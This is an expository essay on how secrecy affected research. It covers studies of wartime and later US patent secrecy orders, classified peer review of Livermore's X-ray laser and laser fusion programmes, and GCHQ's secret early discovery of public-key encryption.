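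The long secrecy also covered the failure of the convoy cipher. After the war, Commander Tighe of the Admiralty's Signals Division wrote a report on it, which the navy considered so disturbing that it made only three copies. A digest of the report concluded that small economies in cipher security had "very nearly lost us the war." That is probably too strong, because the U-boats suffered their decisive defeat in May 1943, while the Germans were still reading the cipher and passing more of its contents to their captains than ever. Tighe had written the report to prevent a repetition, but three copies could reach very few of the officers who would choose the navy's next ciphers.

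## Secret patents in the Second World War

The US government made thousands of inventions secret during the war and released nearly all of them at once when it ended. Their patents therefore allow something closer to a measurement of how often secrecy does harm, which individual cases can't show. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2023) compares inventions that stayed secret for longer and shorter periods. Long secrecy made it less likely that anyone would later build on an invention if its inventor worked outside the government's war research. The paper finds no such loss for the government's research contractors, who filed most of the secret patents.

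### The wartime orders

A patent gives an inventor the sole right to exploit an invention for some years in return for publishing how it works. On 1 July 1940 Congress allowed the patent office to forbid an inventor to disclose an invention, and to withhold the patent for as long as it thought necessary, if publication might harm public safety or defence. An inventor who disobeyed could lose the patent and, from 1941, faced up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The law provided no appeal, but inventors could offer their inventions to the government and seek payment later.

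Patent examiners sent any application that seemed relevant to defence to reviewers from four war agencies. One agency's recommendation was enough to impose secrecy, but all four had to agree to lift it early, which took two to six months. An official wrote in 1945 that the natural tendency was to "play it safe". By the end of the war the patent office had issued about 11,200 secrecy orders, roughly one for every 25 applications. In the peak year the orders covered 61% of radar patents, but they also covered a good deal of work on synthetic rubber and fuel production, which had large civilian markets.

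On 30 August 1945 the patent office announced that it would lift all secrecy orders on 30 November, except those the agencies asked to keep. Fewer than 800 remained at the end of the year, mostly on nuclear inventions.

### Comparing long and short secrecy

Gross found 8,475 of the secret applications, about three-quarters of the total, in the files of three wartime agencies. By 1979, 6,353 of these had become patents, which he could track. His ordinary patents include the secret ones he could not identify, which should make the differences between the two groups look smaller than they were. The files also gave him a comparison group of 13,131 patents that reviewers had considered for secrecy and then released.

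He measured later work mainly through citations, the references in a patent to earlier related inventions. The secret patents eventually received about two and a half more citations than similar patents, against an average of 4.6. This difference doesn't show that secrecy helps, because the reviewers had deliberately picked important inventions.

Gross therefore relied on the secrecy orders having ended together. An application from late 1940 could stay secret for five years, while one from the spring of 1945 stayed secret for only a few months. Since every patent takes time to examine, secrecy delayed the 1940 patents by about two and a half years and the 1945 patents by almost nothing. He compared secret patents with others filed in the same year and technical class, then checked whether those kept secret longer did worse relative to their comparison group. If the reviewers applied the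 same standard throughout the war, the greater importance of secret inventions does not bias this comparison.

He left out the Manhattan Project's patents because the government had exempted them from the general release. They took ten to twelve years to appear no matter when the project had filed them, so he could not use them to compare long and short secrecy.

### Later inventions

Among patents from inventors and firms without contracts from Vannevar Bush's wartime research agency, secret patents filed in 1945 were 13 percentage points more likely, relative to their peers, to be cited at least once than secret patents filed in 1940 (95% confidence interval, 4 to 22 points). This difference is substantial, since about 86% of all patents were eventually cited.

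Secrecy seems to have affected whether anyone took up an invention more than whether it became influential. The effect was clearest for a first or second citation and was not detectable at four or more. It was also concentrated in patents filed three or four years after the original. Gross concludes that secrecy prevented a generation of follow-on inventions but did not make people permanently forget the originals.

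For the agency's contractors, the same comparison gives a difference of −2 points, with an interval from −9 to 6, which rules out an effect as large as the one for outsiders. Contractors filed between 60% and 80% of the secret patents in each year of the war. When Gross combined the two groups, the difference was only 3 points and could easily have been chance. An effect that appears only after a researcher divides the sample deserves some suspicion, but this division had a good reason, because contractors could ask permission to show their secret inventions to others, especially military suppliers.

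The reviewers' standards may have changed during the war. They imposed secrecy on about 25% of the patents they considered in 1941 and 40% in 1945. If they had become less selective, the later secret patents would have been less important and Gross would have underestimated the harm. If examiners had started sending them stronger candidates, he would have overestimated it. Longer patents tend to receive more citations, and he found no sign that the length of secret patents changed differently from that of others. The same was true of patents that reviewers had considered and released. These findings are fairly reassuring, though they cannot exclude a change in some quality that nobody recorded.

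Citations are also an imperfect measure of how ideas spread. Examiners, not inventors, apparently chose nearly all of them at that time, so a citation shows that two inventions were closely related but not that one inventor had learned from the other. The patent office began printing citations only in February 1947, so the earliest follow-on inventions are missing. Gross got similar results by tracing new technical words through later patent titles, but fewer than a hundred of those words came from secret patents.

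A harder problem is that the orders withheld patent rights as well as information. An owner who could not exclude rivals or sell the invention had less reason to improve it, and other firms had nothing to license. Gross partly checked for this by comparing citations by other firms with self-citations. A firm always knows about its own secret inventions, so a loss of information should reduce only citations by other firms. He found a clear effect of 12 points on those citations and no clear effect on self-citations. But the estimate for self-citations was 5 points, with an interval from −10 to 20, so the two effects could be the same size. The study therefore measures the combined harm from lost information and lost rights, and does not separate the two.

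### Firms and their products

Gross also looked at whether secrecy changed what firms did after the war. For firms that had patented before 1940 and had received at least one secrecy order, he calculated the share of their wartime applications in each field that became secret. The chance of filing any patent in a field in 1946–50 fell by 27 percentage points more (interval 9 to 45) for firms whose applications in that field had all become secret than for firms with hardly any secret. The effect was still 25 points in 1956–60. It was larger for small firms and for firms without government research contracts, for which it was 40 points in 1946–50.

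Part of this result may come from how the secrecy rate is calculated. A firm whose only wartime application was made secret has a rate of 100%, while a firm with one secret application out of ten has a rate of 10%. High rates will therefore be common among firms that seldom filed, and those firms are likely to have filed nothing in any given five years. Comparing each firm with its own past removes part of this problem. However, the sample includes only firms that had patented before the war, so the occasional filers among them would tend to stop filing afterwards even without secrecy. The direction of the result is plausible, but its size is less trustworthy than that of the citation result.

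The study cannot show whether the affected firms stopped inventing or only stopped applying for patents. At a meeting in August 1945, officials who ran the program worried that a peacetime version would lead inventors to conceal their inventions.

The evidence that secrecy kept products off the market comes from the catalogues of Du Pont, the largest American chemical manufacturer. Gross searched five editions for 572 chemical terms that had first appeared in the titles of wartime patents. The 1944 catalogue contained none of the 45 terms from secret patents but 50 of the 527 from other patents. If the secret terms had been as common as the rest, about four would have appeared, and the chance of finding none would have been roughly 1%. The 1946 catalogue contained one of the secret terms and 59 of the others, and by 1949 the difference was no longer clear.

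The difference is probably real, but it depends on about four missing words in each catalogue. Most of the effect came from other inventors' patents, so Du Pont may have been unable to license or buy their inventions rather than holding back its own. The result for word stems also weakened when Gross allowed for small errors in the scanned text.

### Whether the secrets stayed out of print

To test whether the policy achieved its purpose, Gross traced new words from wartime patent titles, such as "radar", through the text of other patents and millions of scanned books. Until 1945, words from secret patents showed no unusual growth in use compared with words from other patents. Then their use jumped and stayed high. In books, words from patents that reviewers had considered for secrecy and released showed no such jump.

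This suggests that the technology stayed largely out of public view, but the secrecy orders were not the only cause. Ordinary classification also hid the same subjects, and the end of the war gave the government good reasons to publicise them. The absence of a word from American books also does not show that an enemy lacked the idea, since Germany had radar throughout the war.

### Contractors and classified programs

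The orders were a severe form of external secrecy, and many applied to people who had not chosen secret work. Gross has no data on who could talk to whom inside a laboratory, so his results cannot show how compartmentalization affected research. They also do not measure morale or how well researchers caught errors.

The contractors are the group in the study most like scientists inside a classified program. They also could not publish openly, but they could get permission to share inventions with other trusted people, and long secrecy did not noticeably reduce later work on their inventions. This fits the experience of Los Alamos and British radar, where people could share ideas within a closed group. But many contractors were large firms such as Bell Labs and General Electric, with big research staffs and the government as a paying customer. Any of these advantages could have protected them,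 even if permission to share made little difference.

### The Invention Secrecy Act

Peace with Japan would have ended the wartime powers and exposed inventions that were still secret, so Congress made patent secrecy permanent in the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, according to *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026). Secrecy orders now last one year, but agencies can renew them. Inventors can appeal, but the list of sensitive subjects is itself secret, so they may not know what to argue against. The last list to become public, from 1971, included solar generators and inflatable boats. The patent office uses the power far less than it did in wartime. Between 2005 and 2015 it issued about one order for every 5,000 applications.

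De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024), in *Do patents enable disclosure?*, studied secret patents filed between 1982 and 2000 whose secrecy orders the government later lifted. Later patents cannot cite an invention while it is secret, so they examined the older patents that each secret invention had built on. They matched these with older patents that had led to an ordinary, published invention, came from the same technical class and year, and had received the same number of citations before the secrecy began. If secrecy interrupts a line of research, the older patents at its start should attract less new work from then on.

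Where the secrecy lasted more than three years, the older patents received 1.35 fewer citations during that time, with an interval of about 0.9 to 1.8. This reduction is 41% of the average for the whole sample, or 36% of the average for the comparison group. A model better suited to counts gives a reduction of 29%. The gap did not close in the five years after publication.

As a check, de Rassenfosse and colleagues examined secrecy orders that lasted less than a year and found no significant reduction. These orders should have had no effect, because patents then took about two years to be published anyway. The estimate for the secrecy period alone is too imprecise to exclude a 40% reduction, but the estimate that extends five years further does exclude it.

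Their study compares secrecy with openness in peacetime, while Gross compares long secrecy with short secrecy in a war, so their agreement lends some support to both findings. They also found a smaller proportional loss among defence contractors (about 27% of the contractors' average) than among everyone else (about 72%), which resembles the difference Gross found. But like Gross, they have difficulty separating the effect of lost information from that of delayed patent rights. Their matching also cannot rule out that inventions which stay sensitive for years belong to military lines of work that would have attracted fewer followers anyway.

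*Global Science Sustains U.S. Innovation* (2026) addresses a related question, the effect of keeping foreign knowledge out rather than keeping American inventions secret. It projects from citation records that cutting the United States off completely from foreign science would reduce the productivity of its innovation by 48% across eleven critical technologies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites the 1951 act as a precedent for legal limits on AI research.

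The government has begun to use the act more often. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, new orders rose from 125 in fiscal 2023 to 356 in fiscal 2024, when 6,471 were in force. Both studies could follow only inventions that eventually became public, so neither can measure the harm from orders that the government never lifts.

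## Peer review in Cold War weapons laboratories and the X-ray laser

In Gross's patent study, long secrecy did no measurable harm to inventions by contractors, who could get permission to show them to other trusted people. The American nuclear weapons laboratories had a permanent system for this kind of sharing. During the Cold War they held secret meetings, circulated secret publications and criticised one another's work. Review within this system revealed a serious measurement error in Livermore's X-ray laser, a proposed defence against missiles. It was much less effective at correcting the hopeful letters that the physicist Edward Teller sent to senior officials about the project.

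### Science behind the fence

*Secret Science* (Westwick, 2000) describes how the laboratories built a "classified community". American scientists accepted secrecy after the war partly out of patriotism and partly because they had to work with it. They and their managers set up secret conferences and publications, and committees with overlapping memberships. A Los Alamos physicist with a new result could write it up for cleared colleagues in California and answer their objections at a meeting.

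This partly answers the complaint that a classified report reaches only a handful of readers. But everyone in the community had passed the same security checks, and most depended on the same few agencies for money. The National Academies later objected to the Energy Department's secrecy partly because nobody can predict where valuable ideas will come from.

Laboratories within the classified program also competed with each other. In 1952 the government opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, which Teller had helped to found. Its first two nuclear tests, in the spring of 1953, both fizzled, and the first left more than half its tower standing. Livermore later succeeded with small fission weapons, partly because Los Alamos was busy with the large hydrogen bombs the Air Force wanted. Two laboratories probably tried more ideas than one would have. Each also employed people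 who understood the other's work, were allowed to see much of it, and, as rivals, had some incentive to find mistakes in it.

However, rival laboratories want to win each other's funding as well as find each other's mistakes. The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* reports that Los Alamos and Livermore competed for ten years over another missile-defence laser before the Defense Department chose Los Alamos and Boeing for a $500 million project. With that much money at stake, a rival's objection is easy to dismiss as salesmanship.

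Members of the JASON group were cleared outside reviewers, independent experts with access to a program's secrets so that they could judge it. Most were university scientists who spent part of the year on defence problems, so their careers did not depend on either laboratory and they had less to gain. However, they mostly studied questions that government agencies brought to them, and an agency that didn't want an answer could avoid asking.

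The overlapping committees drew on a fairly small group of people. Marshall Rosenbluth, Jack Ruina and Robert Sproull served on a Pentagon task force on secrecy in 1970. Twenty years later all three were on the panel that wrote the National Research Council's *Second Review of the Department of Energy's Inertial Confinement Fusion Program* (1990). The panel also included Robert Christy, who had worked on implosion during the war, and William Happer, who later complained that reviewers of secret projects tend to come from the same small community. People who know several secret programs can carry ideas between them, but they are less useful for catching errors if they have come to share the same assumptions.

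### The 1970 task force

The Defense Science Board set up that task force under the physicist Frederick Seitz, with Teller among its nine members. In its report, the task force told the Secretary of Defense that the classification system needed "major surgery". None of this criticism came from opponents of weapons research, which makes it more credible.

The task force guessed that tightly controlled information stays secret for about five years on average, and advised the Pentagon not to count on more than one year for anything vital. Rivals could steal a secret or discover it independently, as Britain and China had done with the hydrogen bomb. The guess was too pessimistic for some secrets. Britain hid its success against Enigma from Germany throughout the war, though not from the Soviet Union.

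The task force also thought the Pentagon could reduce classified technical information by perhaps 90%. It would leave research and most early development open, and protect detailed drawings and manufacturing techniques, usually for one to five years. Officials could then guard the remaining tenth properly. The report gives no calculation for the 90%, so the figure is best read as a strong opinion that most technical secrets were not worth keeping.

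It was harsher still on special access programs, which it judged more likely than not to seriously impede difficult technical work. During the Second World War most of the best scientists did secret research full time, so even a tightly restricted program could draw on a good range of them. By 1970 most able scientists had little or nothing to do with the military, and extra restrictions reduced an already small pool. The Manhattan Project's success is therefore a limited guide to later programs, which could not count on including most of the world's experts. But the task force examined only one special access program, code-named Eighth Card, and concluded that the restrictions should never have applied to it.

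Laboratories doing highly classified work were also finding it harder to recruit the most brilliant people. One member predicted that if this continued for ten years, American weapons research would be little better than mediocre. The report attributed part of the decline to isolation and the lack of accountability to scientific peers. The Vietnam War must also have contributed a lot, since many university scientists in 1970 wanted nothing to do with the Pentagon whether or not they could publish.

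The task force cited microwave electronics, computing and nuclear reactors as evidence that openness helps. The American lead in the first two grew after the government released its wartime research in 1946, and civilian reactor work sped up after declassification in the mid-1950s. The task force also doubted that transistors would have developed so well in secret. These examples are plausible, but these fields also attracted a great deal of money and commercial interest, and the report does not separate those effects from the effect of openness.

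The task force warned that secrecy must not stop people from recognising or fixing hidden weaknesses, a warning that fits the Navy's torpedo exploder well. Livermore's X-ray laser also had a hidden weakness, in the measurements of its performance, but the people with access recognised it.

### The X-ray laser

Livermore's weapons scientists wanted to use a nuclear explosion to power an intense beam of X-rays, which might one day destroy Soviet missiles in flight. According to Hecht's *The History of the X-ray Laser*, an equipment failure spoiled their first attempt in 1978, but an underground test in November 1980 succeeded. Teller and his colleague Lowell Wood soon began promoting the idea to the new Reagan administration. Within months, a trade magazine printed leaked results and a plan for missile defence that outside physicists found hard to believe.

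On 23 March 1983 Reagan announced the program that became the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars". Livermore tested the laser again three days later, and the sensors failed. The next test, on 16 December 1983, worked. People later disagreed about how bright the beam was and how soon anyone could turn it into a weapon, but nobody involved in those arguments seriously doubted that the device had produced X-ray laser light.

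### The error that reviewers caught

A weapon would need an extremely bright beam, so the beam's power was the most important measurement. It was also difficult to measure, because the pulse was so intense that it affected the instrument. As a result, early tests gave inaccurate power figures, which led scientists to overestimate the laser's brightness.

Accounts differ over who found the problem. The Los Angeles Times' *30 Members of Congress Urge Delay of ‘Star Wars’ Laser Test* attributes the criticism to experts at Livermore and another weapons laboratory, who said that a key measuring device had a design error. Two members of Congress, drawing on the newspaper's earlier reporting, named Los Alamos, Livermore and JASON as the sources of critical reviews, the first from August 1984. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, looked into their questions.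 GAO's *SDI Program* (1986) says that Livermore's own analysis of the test data raised the doubts. It denies that there was a "design flaw" as such, but says that it cannot explain why in an unclassified document.

GAO interviewed all the critics named in the press, found that they were participants in the program or its peer reviewers, and did not regard them as outside or independent critics. The Los Alamos scientists were useful reviewers because they could see the classified data but did not work at Livermore, and their reputations did not depend on the result.

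Livermore presented its results to the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization in June 1985 and returned in July with revised figures. If the review of August 1984 had already identified this fault, the correction took about eleven months. Wood had used the wrong figures in April 1985 to brief William Casey, the director of the CIA. In the Los Angeles Times article *Pssst. Want to Know a Secret?*, a journalist who had criticised the program writes that Teller once confided a secret success that also turned out to rest on false results.

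The next test, called Goldstone, was due at the end of the year and would cost $30 million. Thirty members of Congress asked the Pentagon to postpone it until the instruments were reliable. The Los Angeles Times' *Congressmen’s Effort to Delay Laser Test Rejected by Pentagon* reported that the Pentagon saw no reason to do so. GAO later agreed with the Pentagon, because Livermore had reconfigured some of the equipment and understood the uncertainties much better. The test took place on 28 December 1985 and, according to Hecht, showed that the beam was dimmer than scientists had thought.

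People with access found the error, and Livermore told its sponsor and changed its equipment. The Navy's torpedo station at Newport had handled its faulty depth recorder much worse.

Open science had also corrected a claim about X-ray lasers, and apparently faster. In 1972 a group at the University of Utah reported spots on film placed behind a thin layer of gelatin, which it took to be signs of X-ray laser light. Other laboratories tried and failed to reproduce the result, and soon lost interest. But the Utah experiment needed only a suitable laser, some chemicals and microscope slides, whereas few laboratories could have repeated an underground nuclear test even if Livermore had published every detail. The critics had to work from Livermore's data, and secrecy limited the number of critics.

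### Teller's letters

Correcting what senior officials had heard about the project was harder. GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988) describes the dispute between Teller and Roy Woodruff, who ran Livermore's nuclear design work and, from February 1984, all of its defence programs.

On 22 December 1983, six days after the successful test, Teller wrote to George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, that three measured quantities were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions and that the X-ray laser was ready for engineering. Livermore's predictions came largely from computer models, so close agreement would mean that its scientists understood the physics. Woodruff thought Teller's claims were premature. In a letter dated 28 December, he proposed to say "solid qualitative agreement" instead, and to add that many physics questions were still open, that nobody had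 established a military use, and that the laser was not ready for engineering. Roger Batzel, the laboratory's director, said he preferred that Woodruff not send the letter, and Woodruff didn't.

A year later Teller wrote to Paul Nitze, the chief arms control negotiator, and Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser. By then he was mainly promoting a far brighter version of the laser called Super-Excalibur, which was mostly theoretical and which Livermore had not yet tried in a nuclear test. Teller told Nitze that one device the size of an executive desk could potentially shoot down the whole Soviet land-based missile force, if all the missiles rose into its field of view.

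In a reply dated 31 January 1985, Woodruff wrote that a weapon with anything like those abilities was "Not impossible, but very unlikely." He added that, at current funding, the laboratory could not reach even the brightness goal of Excalibur, the original version, before the end of the century. With about $150 million a year for several years, it could reach that goal sooner, but a complete weapon would take further years and several billion dollars. Batzel preferred that he not send this letter either.

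Batzel's reasons had some merit. Keyworth was a physicist who had led a division at Los Alamos, had heard briefings on the laser, and knew that Teller was a "technical optimist". Teller's later letters contained many qualifications and violated no laws of physics. Batzel also told GAO that he had no quarrel with Woodruff's technical comments to Nitze but did not want him discussing budgets with an official outside the Energy Department. That objection would have justified deleting a paragraph about money, but it was a weak reason to withhold the whole letter.

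Woodruff resigned from his post in October 1985. In April 1987 he filed a grievance with the University of California, which ran the laboratory, and critics of Star Wars released it that October. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Teller Gave Flawed Data on X-Ray Laser, Scientist Says* (1987), he wrote that staying on would have lent his credibility to what Teller and Wood were saying. He also accused Batzel of downgrading him to an entry-level job after he resigned. The university's adviser on the laboratories considered the technical dispute a valid difference of opinion. When reporters asked Woodruff which statements were wrong, he said they would never know because the information was legitimately classified.

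### GAO's findings

GAO gave Woodruff only limited support. It found that most of the statements he had challenged were similar to the laboratory's official statements, some of which were his own.

On 13 January 1984, about two weeks after drafting his first correction, Woodruff sent Keyworth and other officials a memorandum. He wrote that two of Teller's three quantities were "in excellent quantitative agreement with predictions", which is if anything stronger than Teller's wording. He used the word "qualitative" only for the third, but he did say that the laboratory needed more experiments before anyone could judge whether a weapon was feasible. Part of the dispute was about the meaning of "quantitative", because GAO found that Livermore's scientists had no agreed threshold, such as 80%, for when agreement counted as quantitative.

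The official timetables were not much more cautious than Teller's. Presentations in 1982 and 1983 and a program plan in 1984 gave dates for achieving Excalibur's brightness that generally supported his. Those dates assumed budgets that the program never received. Soon after Teller's letters of December 1984, Woodruff and the program's managers also began to mention Super-Excalibur's much higher goal, though never with a specific date. In February 1985 Woodruff wrote in a draft that it was "much too early to sell this as anything more than a concept." He circulated that draft inside the laboratory but sent the Energy Department a milder version, which said that the physics might prove difficult.

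Livermore's scientists disagreed when GAO asked them about the contested statements. Most of those who gave an opinion thought it conceivable, or at least not impossible, that the laboratory could reach Super-Excalibur's brightness within a few years, especially with considerable support. Most also considered Wood's claims to the CIA about energy and efficiency technically correct, given the results available before the correction, although some thought listeners could misunderstand him.

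Woodruff had other chances to give his view. He met Keyworth briefly in February 1984. A year later he spent about two hours with Nitze and went through Teller's letter in considerable detail, but left nothing in writing. He explained his objections to most of the people who had received copies of Wood's CIA briefing, but he never reached Casey or McFarlane.

Other evidence favours Woodruff. George Miller, who succeeded him, agreed that the laser had not been ready for engineering in 1983 and said it still wasn't in 1988. In February 1986 a congressional committee asked Batzel whether any quantitative data supported the claim about a desk-sized weapon. He said there were none, though he told GAO that no data refuted it either. GAO did not check whether official statements had made the same claim, so its finding of similarity does not cover Teller's most extravagant promise.

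GAO checked whether Teller and Wood had departed from the laboratory's official statements, without trying to decide who was right. Teller could have matched the official position because he was being reasonable or because the whole laboratory was too optimistic. The second explanation seems better, since the beam turned out dimmer than Livermore had believed and the project never produced a weapon. The comparison is also hard to check because the redacted public version of GAO's report replaces dates with phrases such as "in the foreseeable future", so a reader cannot tell how close the two timetables were.

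The Energy Department had already commissioned two inquiries of its own, from George Dacey, president of the Sandia weapons laboratory, and John Foster, a former director of Livermore. They concluded that Teller and Wood had been optimistic but had spoken as individuals. Foster reported that the officials who heard them did not feel misled and regarded the claims as the usual advocacy for a visionary technology. Dacey thought Batzel was entitled to ask Woodruff not to put his objections in writing, but conceded that the record would have been more complete if Woodruff had documented them better.

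In 1989 Representative Pete Stark called GAO's report biased and demanded a retraction, according to another of The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs*. GAO refused, saying that some of the scientists might since have changed their opinions but that it had accurately reported what they told it. A congressional committee looked into claims that GAO had "whitewashed" the affair, according to a further issue of the *Briefs*.

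### How much secrecy had to do with it

Batzel, not a classification rule, stopped Woodruff's letters. Woodruff and the people he wanted to write to all had clearance, and the recipients plainly needed to know whether the laser would work. A director in an open laboratory might also have preferred that a manager not contradict its famous founder in writing. Quist counts wrong decisions by officials who lacked the relevant facts among the harms of classification, but office politics was the main obstacle here.

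Secrecy left Woodruff few other ways to correct the record. In an open field, he could have published a paper, physicists at other universities could have challenged Teller's calculations, and Nitze's staff could have telephoned any of them. Instead, the correction depended on a few conversations. Later officials could read Teller's letters on file, while Woodruff's side of the argument survived mainly in people's memories.

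The best-placed outside reviewers did not evaluate how a nuclear explosion would power an X-ray laser, which was central to the dispute at Livermore. The American Physical Society studied beam weapons and concluded that even an informed decision about them would require at least a decade of intensive research. But the study's terms, printed in Physics Today (1987), excluded any attempt to evaluate the laser's nuclear power source.

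In July 1988 the Energy Secretary, John Herrington, told weapons scientists to settle such disputes inside the laboratory, and said during the same visit that he backed Teller. The Los Angeles Times' *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public* reports Woodruff's answer that giving technical assessments was part of his job, regardless of who used them. Herrington's advice was less convincing because Woodruff had already tried it, arguing with his director in private for two years before he resigned. The public heard about the dispute only after someone leaked his grievance.

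A written correction might not have changed anything. Congress kept funding Star Wars despite plenty of public criticism. Reagan supported research on the X-ray laser but resisted putting a new generation of nuclear weapons in space, so Teller's letters did not get him everything he wanted.

Livermore's other X-ray laser project offers a rough comparison. It used a large laboratory laser instead of a bomb, and its scientists could talk about it openly. They got a convincing result in July 1984 and announced it that October at a physics meeting, where Szymon Suckewer of Princeton University reported a similar result from a much smaller and cheaper machine. Researchers elsewhere went on to build X-ray lasers that fit on a table. The bomb-powered device was arguably first, but Hecht doubts that its results will ever appear in the open literature. Publication clearly helped the laboratory version,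 but so did the ability to fire it several times a day.

### Laser fusion

Laser fusion, another partly secret Livermore project, uses powerful lasers to compress and heat a tiny capsule of hydrogen fuel until the nuclei fuse and release energy. The government classified some of the physics because it matters for nuclear weapons as well as power stations. By 1972, when Science News published *Declassification Reveals Progress in Laser Fusion*, the government had begun to release parts of the subject. Important details of Livermore's experiments and computer models stayed secret for two more decades, so its scientists could describe their progress only in general terms.

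In December 1993 the Energy Department declassified more of the laser fusion program under Secretary Hazel O'Leary's openness initiative. Physics Today's *Veil of Secrecy is Lifted from Parts of Livermore’s Laser Fusion Program* (1994) reports that by then scientists in other countries were publishing their own work, which often duplicated earlier American results that outsiders had not seen. Secrecy had delayed these scientists without stopping them, and it had denied American scientists credit for getting there first. Foreign groups had also spent time and money on problems that Livermore had already solved. After 1993 researchers in Japan, Germany and elsewhere could examine the experiments at Nova, then the world's most powerful fusion laser, in more detail.

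The secret work does not seem to have been poor. The National Research Council panel of 1990 visited nearly all the laboratories involved and was impressed by the level of their science. It thought the program attracted extremely able people, which is hard to reconcile with the 1970 prediction of mediocrity, though much of laser fusion was open enough for its scientists to publish. The panel also complained that the laboratories were so eager for a huge new facility that they had left important experiments undone on their existing machines. It wanted several laboratories to share the next big step, which Livermore would otherwise have taken alone, because wider participation would speed up the work and make the results more credible.

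The panel saw the results of secret underground experiments and still shared much of the program's optimism. It believed that a laser costing less than $400 million could probably ignite the fuel by the end of the 1990s. Livermore first achieved ignition in December 2022, at a facility that had cost about $3.5 billion. Seven of the panel's seventeen members had also served on the previous review, so they may have been too close to the program to doubt it. But ignition was much harder than almost anyone expected, and most of the delay came after declassification, when outsiders could read far more of the evidence, so secrecy is unlikely to be the main reason the forecast was wrong.

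Some insiders had a much lower opinion of how the program treated criticism. In *DOE Fusion Managers and Science* (1997), Mueller, a retired Los Alamos physicist, accuses the Energy Department of silencing dissenters and choosing reviewers who would give it the answers it wanted. He believed that managers had closed Antares, a fusion laser at Los Alamos, mainly because they feared what new data might show. GAO's *Nuclear Science* (1990) attributes the closure to a technical problem. The laser's long-wavelength light produced electrons that heated the fuel too early, and both the department and the laboratory thought a remedy would be impractical and expensive. Mueller also favoured a competing type of laser, which the 1990 panel had considered but not recommended.

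Mueller's complaint is still useful because he wrote it more than three years after the declassification. He described reviews that remained closed and managers who continued to punish disagreement. Releasing the data had not by itself changed who sat on the review panels or what happened to people who objected.

At the end of the decade, allegations of Chinese spying nearly halted the Energy Department's declassification effort. Many speakers at a Belfer Center meeting on the subject warned that the reaction in Congress and the department was damaging morale at the weapons laboratories.

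## Secret cryptography at GCHQ and the NSA

Outsiders could do research on ciphers with little more than mathematics and a computer, whereas they could not repeat Livermore's nuclear tests. From the 1970s, researchers in universities and companies worked on some of the same problems as two secret agencies, GCHQ, the British successor to Bletchley Park, and the National Security Agency (NSA), its American counterpart. Both agencies have since released part of what they knew, so the results can be compared. The secret work was often ahead, in one case by about sixteen years. But GCHQ made little use of its best discovery, and an outsider found a flaw in the NSA's Clipper chip nine months after cleared experts had endorsed its cipher.

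### Public-key encryption

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a key, the secret setting that scrambles and unscrambles them. Banks and armies sent keys by courier, which was expensive and carried the risk that the courier would sell them. Public-key encryption removes the need for a shared secret. The recipient makes a pair of keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key will decrypt it. Singh's *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography* compares this to leaving open padlocks at every post office and keeping the only key at home.

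In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, written inside GCHQ in 1987, James Ellis recalls that everyone, himself included, thought secret communication was obviously impossible unless both sides already shared a secret, so nobody had a reason to look for a way to do it. He changed his mind after reading a 1944 Bell Telephone report, which proposed that the person receiving a call add noise to the line and subtract it again at their own end. An eavesdropper would hear only noise, even though the speakers had shared no secret beforehand. In January 1970 Ellis proved that a version for written messages could exist in principle, using impossibly large look-up tables. He wrote that his number theory was too weak for him to find a practical version.

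Nobody else at GCHQ found a solution for almost four years. In 1973 Clifford Cocks joined, having left a doctorate in number theory at Oxford unfinished. He heard about the problem from his mentor and worked out the basis of a solution overnight. In his method the private key is a pair of large prime numbers and the public key is their product, N. The sender writes the message as a number, raises it to the power N, divides by N and sends the remainder. With the small primes 5 and 7, N is 35 and the message 2 becomes 18. A recipient who knows the primes can work out which power recovers the message, in this case the fifth. Raising 18 to the fifth power and dividing by 7 leaves a remainder of 2. A message larger than 6 needs a second calculation of the same kind with the other prime. Anyone else must first find the primes from N, which is impractically slow if they are large enough.

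Another young mathematician at GCHQ, Malcolm Williamson, found a way for two people to agree on a key in public. They start from a number *x* that everyone knows. One picks a secret number *a* and sends *x*ᵃ, and the other picks *b* and sends *x*ᵇ. Each raises what they receive to their own secret power, so both end up with *x*ᵃᵇ. (They keep only remainders after division by another public number, which is what makes *a* and *b* hard to recover.)

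University researchers in the United States found both methods independently. The dates below come from the papers Ellis lists.

| Result | Inside GCHQ | In the open | GCHQ's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret, as an idea | Ellis, January 1970 | Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, June 1976 | Over 6 years |
| Encryption using the product of two primes | Cocks, November 1973 | Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, April 1977 | Over 3 years |
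| Agreeing on a key in public | Williamson, August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 3 months |
| Encryption using the "knapsack" problem | Not found | Ralph Merkle and Hellman, October 1977 | None |

The third lead was longer than it appears, because Williamson wrote up his method well after he thought of it. The knapsack scheme was little loss to GCHQ, because its security turned out to be weak.

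Open researchers found the prime-number method later than GCHQ, but they took ten months to get there from the published idea, whereas GCHQ took nearly four years. Since Cocks solved the problem almost as soon as he heard it, GCHQ's delay seems to have come mostly from not getting the problem to a number theorist sooner. External secrecy made that harder, because most number theorists worked in universities and could not be told about it. Attitudes inside GCHQ also mattered. Cocks says that some of the people who had failed to make progress thought Ellis's idea was "crazy", and he believes it helped that he did not know how many had tried.

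### Why GCHQ did little with it

GCHQ told its intelligence allies about Cocks's method but did not adopt it. In Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, Cocks says that the agency seriously considered adopting it and concluded, correctly at the time, that it was too expensive. The method was meant to save money on delivering keys, but it would have needed special hardware and still been very slow. Williamson (1976), in *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption*, estimated that a small computer of the day would take about five minutes to agree on a single 1,600-bit key.

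Williamson had also come to doubt "the whole theory of non-secret encryption" because he could not prove that his method was secure, and this was one reason he had taken so long to write it up. He admitted that nobody could prove the security of ordinary ciphers either. He knew that outside researchers were publishing work on how hard such calculations must be, but regretted that he lacked the background to understand it. A university mathematician could have taken the problem to one of those researchers, but Williamson could not show them his method.

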